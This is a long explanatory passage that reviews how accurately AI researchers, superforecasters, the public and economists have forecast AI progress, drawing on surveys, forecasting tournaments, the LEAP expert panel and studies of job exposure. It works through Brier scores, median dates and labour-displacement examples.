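A survey can avoid the bias towards famous predictions by asking researchers who wouldn't otherwise publish a prediction. In an early survey in 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups, including 100 of the most cited AI authors, when machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching human level. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a later posting of the results, gives median dates for the 50% chance that range from 2040 to 2050 by group. The averages were much later, up to 2097, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and a few very distant dates raise the average but have little effect on the median.

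Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has run the main series of surveys since 2016. She invites everyone who has recently published at leading AI conferences, and in 2023 she expanded the list from two venues to six. Each date below is the one by which respondents collectively gave the milestone a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
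|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Another 1,580 researchers answered the 2024 survey, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

Critics worry that the roughly 85% who didn't answer in 2023 may hold different views. Researchers who think a lot about human-level AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. They also tested for bias in who took part, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. But a normal response rate doesn't rule out bias, and the mix of respondents can affect the results. Respondents who took their first degrees in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others.

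The headline dates also depend on how the analysts combine the answers. Each respondent provided three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve for high-level machine intelligence reaches 50% in 2047, so that is the headline date. People usually call it the median, although it is not the middle respondent's answer.

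Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the data in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and considered taking the median of the forecast curves instead of the average. He thought this would change the numbers a lot, but had very low confidence that it would improve them. He was much surer that reports should show how widely the answers vary. A single date can make thousands of conflicting guesses look like a consensus. The 2023 respondents disagreed so much that their average curve reaches 10% by 2027 and 50% in 2047.

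Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and their forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The obvious explanation for these shifts is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys. Forecasts for specific tasks hardly changed, however. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. If respondents had based their forecasts for human-level AI on the tasks it would have to do, the two kinds of forecast should have shifted by more similar amounts. The larger shifts may reflect a change of mood, or a belief that progress would speed up later.

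### Why two similar questions produced dates 69 years apart

The gap between the predicted dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation was more than 60 years in all three surveys, so it was not the result of one unusual sample.

One explanation given earlier, that respondents pictured employers adopting the machines, seems too weak on its own. Electricity took up to four decades to change US manufacturing, and a similar delay for these machines would account for little more than half of the gap.

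A more promising explanation is that thinking about particular occupations made respondents cautious. Just before they answered, Grace and colleagues had asked them to name a job that would be among the last for machines to take over. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Anyone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for the automation of every job. People who answered the question about tasks had no such prompt, and some may have thought only of typical tasks.

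Other differences in wording could also have affected the answers. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that no major disruption would interrupt scientific progress. "Occupations" may bring physical work to mind more than "tasks" does. Grace and colleagues mention both possibilities but cannot say how much either contributed.

Alexander's simpler explanation is that most respondents had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot, so small changes in wording had large effects. Many had spent their careers on computer vision or robot arms and may never have considered when machines would do everything. He compares them to respondents in a 2010 poll, who were more likely to support military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals".

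Alexander's explanation also fits the earlier finding that asking for years instead of probabilities halved the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence. The surveys are still useful evidence of how AI researchers' opinions change, since Grace kept the wording almost constant. But a date's appearance in a headline is no reason to choose 2047 over 2116, or the reverse. Adamczewski proposes combining the answers to both questions. He is only moderately confident that this is better, but it would at least keep the uncertainty visible.

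### How the surveys' nearer dates turned out

Grace also asked about dozens of narrower milestones, some of which AI has since reached. In early 2023, Alexander checked the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey. By his count, the researchers' predictions were too early on six and too late on six. They got the date exactly right on two, writing a good high-school history essay and playing poker at the level of the World Series champions. The outcome fell outside their 90% range only once, when AI failed to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. These forecasts look impressive given that they were made three years before OpenAI's GPT-2, an early ancestor of ChatGPT.

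Researchers' forecasts for the same milestones were much less accurate in the 2022 survey. Nine milestones happened earlier than the researchers expected and none happened later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had already happened by the time of the survey.

| Milestone | Date in 2016 survey | Date in 2022 survey | When AI reached it |
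|---|---|---|---|
| Poker at World Series level | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Writing simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explaining its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

The milestones that had already been met could have confused respondents, who may have assumed the question meant something harder. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. They were also bad at judging the order in which milestones would be met. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

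Alexander suspects that the 2016 survey did so well and the 2022 survey so badly because researchers in both years were mostly expressing how hard each task felt. Easy tasks felt about three years away, middling ones five to ten years and very hard ones about 50. A researcher who always takes "fairly hard" to mean seven years away will predict 2023 when asked in 2016 and 2029 when asked in 2022. If AI does the task in 2023, the first prediction is right and the second is six years too late, even though the researcher used the same method for both.

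He tested this by comparing the two sets of dates. If the researchers had held firm views, their dates would have changed only in response to new evidence. If they had followed Platt's law strictly, every date would have moved six years later. The median date moved three years later, halfway between the two, even though AI's rapid progress over those six years should have made the dates earlier. The good results from 2016 are therefore a weaker reason to trust AI researchers than they first appear.

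The largest errors were about mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers thought that AI was 22 years from proving theorems that top journals would publish. In May 2026, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician wrote that they would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, "without any hesitation". The disproof came 40 years earlier than researchers predicted in the 2016 survey and about 19 years earlier than they predicted in the 2023 survey.

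Researchers expected AI to take even longer to solve famous unsolved problems. In 2023 they predicted that AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or about 2050. In December 2024, according to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. The expected date had apparently moved later after another year of rapid progress, as Platt's law would suggest.

It took 21 months. In September 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids, and dozens of other open problems were solved in the months around it. The Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers, was proved on 20 November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits the proof to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research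 into days* (2026) reports that a computer has checked it. People may argue about how much credit belongs to Alpöge, but the forecast was 28 years out on any plausible answer.

Better-informed forecasters also failed to predict it. Todd had followed AI closely and was more optimistic than most, but he gave only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many AI experts probably assumed the same, which was reasonable because there was not yet evidence that any system could have new ideas.

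This failure undermines the reasoning behind the late dates for human-level AI. The 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a famous maths problem three years after high-level machine intelligence arrived, as if the problem were among the last things AI would manage. Anyone who still relies on the date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence needs a reason that doesn't depend on mathematics being so hard. The failure doesn't mean that human-level AI will also arrive 28 years early, because high-level machine intelligence must include physical work, and progress in mathematics may reveal little about that. The same respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house by about 2040, a decade before it solved the maths problem, but the maths came first.

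## Comparisons of experts, superforecasters and the public on the same questions

AI researchers badly underestimated progress in mathematics, but that doesn't show anyone else would have done better. Testing this requires different groups to answer the same questions before anyone knows the results. Sarma and colleagues list a shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses, but several projects since 2021 have produced enough to compare the groups over one to three years.

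### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on particular threats, answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

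The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Across all subjects, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

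Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more than the experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
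| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad question had a yes-or-no answer, so it is easy to work out the Brier scores:

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

The experts did better, but both scores are close to 1, the worst possible. If AI had failed to win gold by then, the experts would have scored 0.007 and the superforecasters 0.001. The superforecasters' greater caution worsened their score by about 17 times the small amount it would have improved it if AI had failed. Over many questions like this one, a forecast of 2.3% beats a forecast of 8.6% only if fewer than about one in 18 of the events happen.

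The four AI outcomes are weaker evidence for trusting the experts than they may seem, because all four resulted from the rapid improvement of large language models. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the four ratios would make the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' view of AI as on the superforecasters'. If they count as a single event, the ratio is only between two and four.

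The climate questions are another reason for caution about the AI experts' lead. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Specialists in both subjects expected more technological progress than generalists did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts' lead may therefore reflect optimism about their own field as well as knowledge of it.

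### The public, simple rules and medians

The institute also tested educated members of the public, who did far worse than either the experts or the superforecasters. Their accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median tournament participant, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. In Tetlock's earlier studies of politics, by contrast, untrained newspaper readers had matched the experts over the long term.

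Yet individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two formulas that require no expertise, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The formulas' success therefore partly reflects the organisers' choice of questions. They are still a useful minimum standard, since an expert who can't beat them adds little to the forecast.

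Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians probably beat the no-change formula, though the evidence is weak. They did not beat trend extrapolation.

Taking the median of several forecasts removes errors that people make in different directions but not errors they share, such as underestimating AI in 2022. Suppose five people forecast that AI will score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 90 on a test, and it scores 62. The individual forecasts are wrong by about 14 points on average, but the median, 60, is wrong by only two, because the errors fall on both sides of the result. If all five had forecast 30 points less, the median would be wrong by 32 points and the individual forecasts by 30 on average.

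### Short-term accuracy and long-term views

The organisers had also hoped the tournament would help settle disagreements about the distant future. Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially AI. The two groups discussed their reasons for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither significantly changed the other's mind, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

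The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. If the most accurate participants had mostly taken one side, readers would have had a reason to prefer that side. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who had done well on questions such as hydrogen prices and AI test scores were no more or less likely to be worried about AI than those who had done badly.

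This finding weakens the case for using short-term accuracy to decide whom to believe about human-level AI. It doesn't show that short-term and long-term forecasting skill are unrelated, because nobody yet knows which long-term forecasts are right. More of the tournament's questions will settle in 2030, including what share of people in rich countries are working or looking for work, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave the Bostrom question a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%.

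### What good forecasters of AI test scores knew

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would have reached on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that combines many people's predictions. They did poorly in the first year, expecting AI to score 12.7% on MATH when it scored 50.3%. Steinhardt had the impression that AI experts, including himself, had underestimated progress even more. He then published his own forecasts for 2023.

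Steinhardt did well this time. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the results fell near the middle of his probability ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far outside their range. Steinhardt had already pointed out that combining the methods of two existing systems would give about 74.2% on MMLU, so anyone who understood those systems could see that Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5% was too low.

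Steinhardt also compared the participants in the 2022 tournament. They had forecast scores for 2024, which were not yet known, so he used Metaculus's predictions from August 2023 instead. Scores should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile only 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would be above the experts'. For MATH, the figures were 25% and 15%. This method assumes that Metaculus was about right, but the actual scores later confirmed that the superforecasters had underestimated progress more than the experts had. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind.

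He had two explanations for the experts' improvement since the year before. Experts who volunteer formal forecasts may be better informed than those who don't. The experts in the tournament probably also tried harder, because it asked for exact probabilities and offered small rewards, whereas his earlier impression of experts came from casual conversations. This suggests that an AI researcher's considered forecast deserves more trust than the same researcher's remark to a journalist.

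Hearing news early, which gives forecasters a temporary advantage, may have mattered as much as judgement. In July 2022 a model called Minerva raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%. Around the time of Minerva's release, in the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters had given only a 5% chance that the score would pass 55% by 2024. Steinhardt notes that the experts may have heard about Minerva in time. One tournament participant commented on his post that they had known GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public and had therefore not answered that question.

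Steinhardt's knowledge of AI also helped him divide the MATH forecast into parts. He listed likely improvements, such as larger models and more mathematical training material, and estimated how many points each would add. He thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, and the actual gain was 18. He had identified most of the causes but forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. Identifying those causes is better evidence of understanding than a lucky guess would be, though it comes from one forecaster and two tests.

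### A survey that came close

The survey of forecasts for 2025 mentioned earlier produced some of the most accurate medians so far. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and the social network X. Epoch AI later reviewed the results with the survey's organisers. The starting values below are the ones respondents saw, before OpenAI's o3 model raised several of the scores.

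| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
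| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified and 77% of those for FrontierMath contained it, so these respondents were fairly well calibrated on test scores. For revenue, only 58% did. The starting value for revenue was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling from the true end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

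The respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent any profession. Seniority can't explain their success, because 73% had some experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Expecting human-level AI early can't explain it either, because respondents who expected it later did just as well. But that comparison included few, if any, real sceptics, since half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and nine-tenths by 2040.

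Their main advantages were probably that they followed AI closely and had to forecast only a year ahead. OpenAI announced o3 around the time the survey opened, with a reported FrontierMath score of 24%, compared with 2% for earlier models. People who answered before the announcement forecast scores about 30% too low, while those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high, so the news made the forecasts much more accurate without anyone becoming a better forecaster.

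More distinguished forecasters made less accurate forecasts for the same test. Todd, who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The self-selected respondents had predicted 40% by the end of 2025. Part of the difference may come from the scores they started from, since OpenAI measured o3 at about 25% but Epoch AI's own test gave it 18.7%. Even so, keen amateurs and junior researchers forecast the next year's AI more accurately than most members of a panel that includes prominent academics.

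### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people regularly since mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's aim as mapping what experts, superforecasters and the public believe about AI, and why. In the second survey, described in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy organisations.

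LEAP avoids some weaknesses of the surveys of AI researchers. The same people answer repeatedly, so the organisers can see whether individuals change their minds. Many questions concern the next year or two, so outsiders will be able to check the panel's record. The panel also includes economists, who know more than AI researchers about how employers might respond to AI.

The economists' forecasts were much like those of the other experts. In the first three surveys, the institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, such as economists and computer scientists, and found a statistically significant difference in only 32. Chance alone would produce about 20. These results don't support the common belief that economists expect less from AI than the people who build it. They may be weaker evidence about the professions as a whole, though, since economists who agree to answer regular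 questions about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

The public differs more from the experts. In the first three surveys it expected less progress on 71% of the questions and more on 21%. The gap between experts and superforecasters is smaller and has begun to change direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth survey, from April and May 2026:

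| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI has a 50% chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Expected importance of AI by 2040, on a ten-point scale | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Share who expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42% |

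On the scale of importance, credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, superforecasters raised their estimate by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. The superforecasters started below the experts and were catching up, as people who revise their forecasts in response to evidence should, so their scepticism in 2022 is not a reliable guide to their current views.

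### The panel's date for human-level AI

The same survey asked when AGI would arrive. The institute defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panel's members agree that it has. A footnote gives a different standard, the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, so there is some doubt about which standard the forecasters had in mind.

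The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Quoting 2050 without that assumption overstates how likely the experts thought AGI was by then. Someone who held the median expert views would give AGI by 2050 an overall probability of 40% (80% of 50%). The experts also gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 on the same assumption, which makes 60% overall. That person would therefore put the date by which AGI is as likely as not in the late 2050s.

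That is decades later than the Metaculus median of November 2030. The definitions differ, and the surveys of AI researchers show how much wording can matter, but the panel's early results also give reason to suspect that its dates are too late. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader's comment on the report points out that the test set had only 15 problems, so the forecasts amounted to about two solved problems in 2026 and five by the end of 2030.

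AI also progressed faster than forecast on longer tasks. When the eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success took a human expert an hour and a half. All three groups expected this length to roughly double by the end of the year. It did so on 8 May, before the survey closed, when METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

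Experts on the panel also gave a median probability of 60% that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. A quarter gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one in September 2026, about a year after they answered. A 60% forecast of an event that happens gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though this one happened 14 years before the deadline. Forecasters can score well on a question with a distant deadline while being badly wrong about the timing, which is often what a government or a student most needs to know.

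### The panel's forecasts about work and other effects

LEAP's experts expected AI to have only a modest effect on jobs by 2030. In the early surveys, their median forecast was for white-collar employment to grow by 2%, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued.

Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about jobs for people starting their careers. At the 15 largest technology companies, 15% of new employees in 2019 and 2023 had no more than a year's experience. The share had fallen to 7% by the time of the fourth survey. The median expert expected it to be only 7.8% in 2040, while superforecasters expected it to recover to 10%. Some respondents attributed the continued low level to AI and others to the wider economy, so even an accurate forecast of the percentage wouldn't show how many jobs AI had displaced.

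Two later surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute cover more distant possibilities. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes questions about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's people, smaller disasters, and cybercrime. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possible benefits if AI advances quickly. The forecasts of these benefits are conditional on rapid progress, so nobody will be able to score them if progress is slow.

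### A vote share mistaken for a probability

In LEAP's best-known early result, experts predicted that 23% of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" over slow or moderate AI progress as the best description of what had happened by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and reduce years of research to days or weeks. The 23% was reported as the probability of that scenario, but the question, quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …* (2025), asked experts to forecast the panellists' vote shares.

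Two forecasters can give the same answer to LEAP's question and still disagree about how likely rapid progress is to win the panel's vote. In an invented example, Ana is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Ben thinks there is a 20% chance of progress so fast that 95% of the panel will call it rapid, and an 80% chance of slower progress that only 5% will call rapid. His expected share is also 23% (0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 5%), but he gives rapid progress a 20% chance of winning the vote, while Ana gives it no chance.

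The institute corrected its report after the criticism, and now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The error doesn't affect the panel's other forecasts, such as those for test scores and the date of AGI, but the original headline gave policymakers a probability that nobody had asked the experts for. Outsiders found the mistake within days because the institute had published the full wording of its questions.

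### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' predictions over the previous 18 months with what happened. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders had expected it slightly too early. This order of accuracy is nearly the reverse of how much many people would trust the four groups.

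The test scores support Todd's view that most forecasters were too cautious. AI scored 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 97% for 2030. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Forecasts of AI use at work were closer. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

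Todd attributes his mistakes partly to expecting scores to rise by the same number of points each period. Suppose AI's score on a difficult test starts at 2% and doubles every six months. After six months it is 4%, and a forecaster who expects two more points every six months will predict 10% at the end of two years, when continued doubling would bring it to 32%. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, but on a new and difficult test, small early gains can hide fast growth. Todd also didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends.

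His ranking depends heavily on which questions he counted. In an earlier Metaculus contest with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated test scores, as usual, but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In a contest with more questions on topics like the last three, the most cautious groups might have come first.

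Company leaders also look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger, which records four failed predictions. Three are by company leaders, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. By Todd's more generous standard for the leaders, a prediction can take three times as long as promised and still count as "only a little" too optimistic, so a prediction for next year could come true in three years and still qualify. That would be a large error for someone deciding whether to start a four-year degree.

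Todd's 18 months also favoured anyone who expected rapid progress. If AI had returned to its slower pace from before 2024, the same leaders would have been far too optimistic and the superforecasters might have looked wise. However, Hypermind's forecasters were also much too low in 2022, as were the tournament's superforecasters for 2024 and 2025. Repeated errors in the same direction are hard to attribute to the luck of one period, although a reader who now corrects for them is also assuming that the fast trend will continue.

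Todd has a personal interest in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. A finding that almost everyone was too cautious helps to vindicate him. In his favour, he published his misses as well as his successes, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that he now thinks may be too high. Readers can check most of his figures, but he chose which ones to include and how to rank the groups.

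Todd and most of the other forecasters he reviewed correctly expected no large effects on jobs or economic output by now. The groups that most underestimated AI's abilities were therefore still right about its effects on work over this period. But a formula that always predicts no change would also have been right about employment, and would stay right until AI began to displace large numbers of workers. None of these comparisons has yet tested whether any group can predict when that will begin.

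## Economists' forecasts and the employment record

Economists who forecast AI's effect on employment usually estimate what AI could do in each job, then how employers and customers would respond. Readers can compare these forecasts with several years of data on hiring, layoffs and unemployment.

### From a list of tasks to an exposure score

The best-known estimate of jobs at risk appeared in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT. For *The Future of Employment*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford worked with machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on how much each required abilities that machines lacked, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. They called an occupation high-risk if the model gave computers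 more than a 70% chance of being able to do it. These occupations employed 47% of American workers.

The 47% was the share of workers in occupations that computers could probably take over, perhaps within a decade or two, but many news reports presented it as a forecast that almost half of all jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many employers would adopt the technology. Their threshold also exaggerates small differences, since an occupation rated 71% adds all its workers to the total and one rated 69% adds none.

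In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, in a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They used a different method, looking at what individual workers said they did, and found that many people in high-risk occupations also had tasks that were hard to automate. Total US employment grew by 10.9% between 2015 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This growth is hard to reconcile with the headlines, but it doesn't test Frey and Osborne's claim about what was technically possible.

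Later studies mostly rate tasks instead of whole occupations. One of the five datasets behind the Bureau of Labor Statistics' exposure categories comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, and its method has three steps:

1. List the tasks in each occupation, using O*NET, a US government database.
2. Rate each task. It is directly exposed if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and indirectly exposed if the model would also need extra software.
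3. Combine the ratings for each occupation. One version gives indirect exposure half the weight of direct exposure:

Exposure = share of tasks directly exposed + ½ × share indirectly exposed

Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, of which six are directly exposed and eight indirectly. Indirect exposure counts half, so the occupation's exposure is 30% + ½ × 40% = 50%. Eloundou and her colleagues also published a version that ignores indirect exposure and one that gives it full weight. These would put the same occupation at 30% and 70%.

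All five datasets treat an occupation as a set of separate tasks, which can hide bottlenecks. AI may write an estate agent's property descriptions in seconds, but if the agent spends the day driving between viewings, the agency still needs as many agents.

### From exposure to displacement

An economist has to account for cost, adoption, demand and new tasks to turn exposure into a forecast of displacement. A firm will automate a task only if AI, including the cost of catching its mistakes, is cheaper than a worker. Even then, firms take time to adopt it. Lower prices may bring in more customers, and AI may create new kinds of work. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich in which the meat shrinks while the bun, which is checking and supervision, grows.

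The invented example below follows an occupation with a million workers under two sets of assumptions.

| Step | Slow change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working hours exposed to AI | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those hours that are worth automating | 60% | 90% |
| Share of employers that adopt AI | 50% | 90% |
| Time saved where they use it | 50% | 80% |
| Labour saved (the four figures multiplied) | 7.5% | 32.4% |
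| Extra demand from lower prices | 4% | 4% |
| New tasks, as a share of the original hours | 2% | 2% |
| Jobs lost | 18,000 | 277,000 |

Exposure is the same in both columns, but the number of jobs lost is 15 times higher in the second. If demand rose by 10% in the first column instead of 4%, employment would grow.

Published estimates vary almost as much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares several forecasts of AI's effect on total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel started from Eloundou's task ratings and estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Daron Acemoglu estimated only 0.07 points, because he thinks most exposed tasks are either of low value or ones AI can't yet do reliably.

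The investment bank Goldman Sachs goes further and forecasts how many workers AI could displace. Its economist Joseph Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%, and estimates that this could displace up to 9% of workers, as Lichtenberg reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). In August 2025 the bank estimated 6% to 7%, within a range of 3% to 14%, using the same productivity assumption, so the increase doesn't reflect a larger expected gain from AI. Many displaced workers would find other jobs, so the 9% figure isn't a forecast of unemployment.

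### A survey of economists, AI specialists and the public

Karger and his colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for forecasts of the US economy in 2030 and 2050. About half of the AI specialists worked in industry and half in policy organisations. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took an average of eight hours to complete.

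Respondents gave a central forecast, based on all their beliefs about AI and other trends, and conditional forecasts for three scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

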